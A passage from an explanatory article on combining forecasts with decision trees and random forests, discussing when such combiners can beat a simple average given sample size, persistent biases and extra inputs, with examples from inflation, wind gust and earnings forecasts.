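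The study's alternatives include constant weights and weights that drift at random. Both are estimated from the data, so beating them doesn't show that the trees would beat a simple average.

Versions with a single tree performed best, although the usual advice is to use many. Chernis and colleagues take this as a sign that the data support only a few changes in the weights. A single tree is also less risky here than in the retailer's example. The estimation method averages over many sampled versions of the tree, which should smooth its steps and reduce its instability much as a forest would. A split also changes only the weights, so similar component forecasts limit how far the combined forecast can jump.

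The results for US inflation also show why such weights are hard to learn. Business cycle indicators mattered most for the weights while inflation was low, but after the pandemic a time trend mattered most, which suggests that the earlier pattern no longer held. A time trend can capture a past change in the weights but can't predict the next one.

### Conditions for beating the average

The number of past cases matters because a forest has to estimate every correction it makes from them. Suppose that in some situation a simple average has bias b and error variance v. Its mean squared error is then v + b². Subtracting the mean of n independent past errors from the same situation removes the bias but adds estimation error, so the mean squared error becomes v + v/n. The correction therefore helps only if b² is greater than v/n, which means the size of the bias must be more than 1/√n standard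 deviations of the errors.

The next table applies this rule to a combiner that distinguishes eight equally common situations, like a tree with three levels of splits.

| Record | Past cases | Cases per situation | Smallest bias worth correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly panel, 20 years | 80 | 10 | 0.32 standard deviations |
| Wind gusts at one station | about 1,850 | about 230 | 0.07 standard deviations |
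| Analysts' forecasts, one year of companies | about 30,000 | about 3,760 | 0.02 standard deviations |

These thresholds are too low in practice, because neighbouring days have similar weather and companies share the same economy. The ranking should still hold. A forest can usefully correct the bias in a quarterly panel only if it is large, while the forests for weather and earnings could correct much smaller biases.

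The analysts' bias was 0.28 standard deviations for forecasts two years ahead, so about 13 independent cases would have been enough to justify a constant correction. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the bias was only 0.10 standard deviations, and a correction would need about 100 cases. A forecaster with eighty quarters of data would do better to ignore the one-quarter bias, even without splitting the data by situation.

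A training set can have many rows but few independent cases. In the study by Bosch and colleagues, the training data ranged from about 1,000 rows to almost three million, but always came from the same five consecutive periods. If a holiday or a heatwave affected one of these periods, it probably affected many of the series at once. The nonlinear combiners gained the most from additional training periods, which suggests that the trees had been trained on too few different conditions.

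The biases also have to persist. Over the 34 years as a whole, analysts were too optimistic at every horizon, although the bias grew around the internet bubble and the financial crisis. Weather models make errors that recur with the season and the terrain. Schulz and Lerch cite evidence that long archives often produce better corrections than recent data alone, even though weather services update their models during the period the archives cover. Professional forecasters can change their methods after a run of bad forecasts, which would make an old correction wrong.

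Having useful inputs besides the component forecasts also seems to help. In the valley example, the forest needs wind direction to predict whether the average is too high or too low, and the 20 gust forecasts may not reveal that direction. The forests for weather and earnings had such inputs, whereas the boosted trees in the stacking study had only the forecasts and did worse than the median. These studies differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the extra inputs. A panel's growth forecasts may already reflect most of the information in public indicators, in which case adding the indicators would mainly give the trees more irrelevant predictors to choose from.

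When extra inputs help, the simple average is no longer a sufficient benchmark, because the forest uses information that the average lacks. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa's linear models forecast earnings as well as the machine-learning model did, so the apparent gain from trees may have come from the inputs. A fairer test would also include a linear regression that predicts the error of the simple average from the same inputs as the forest. If the forest beats the simple average but not this regression, the regression is the better choice, because it is easier to explain and can follow the component forecasts beyond the range of past outcomes.
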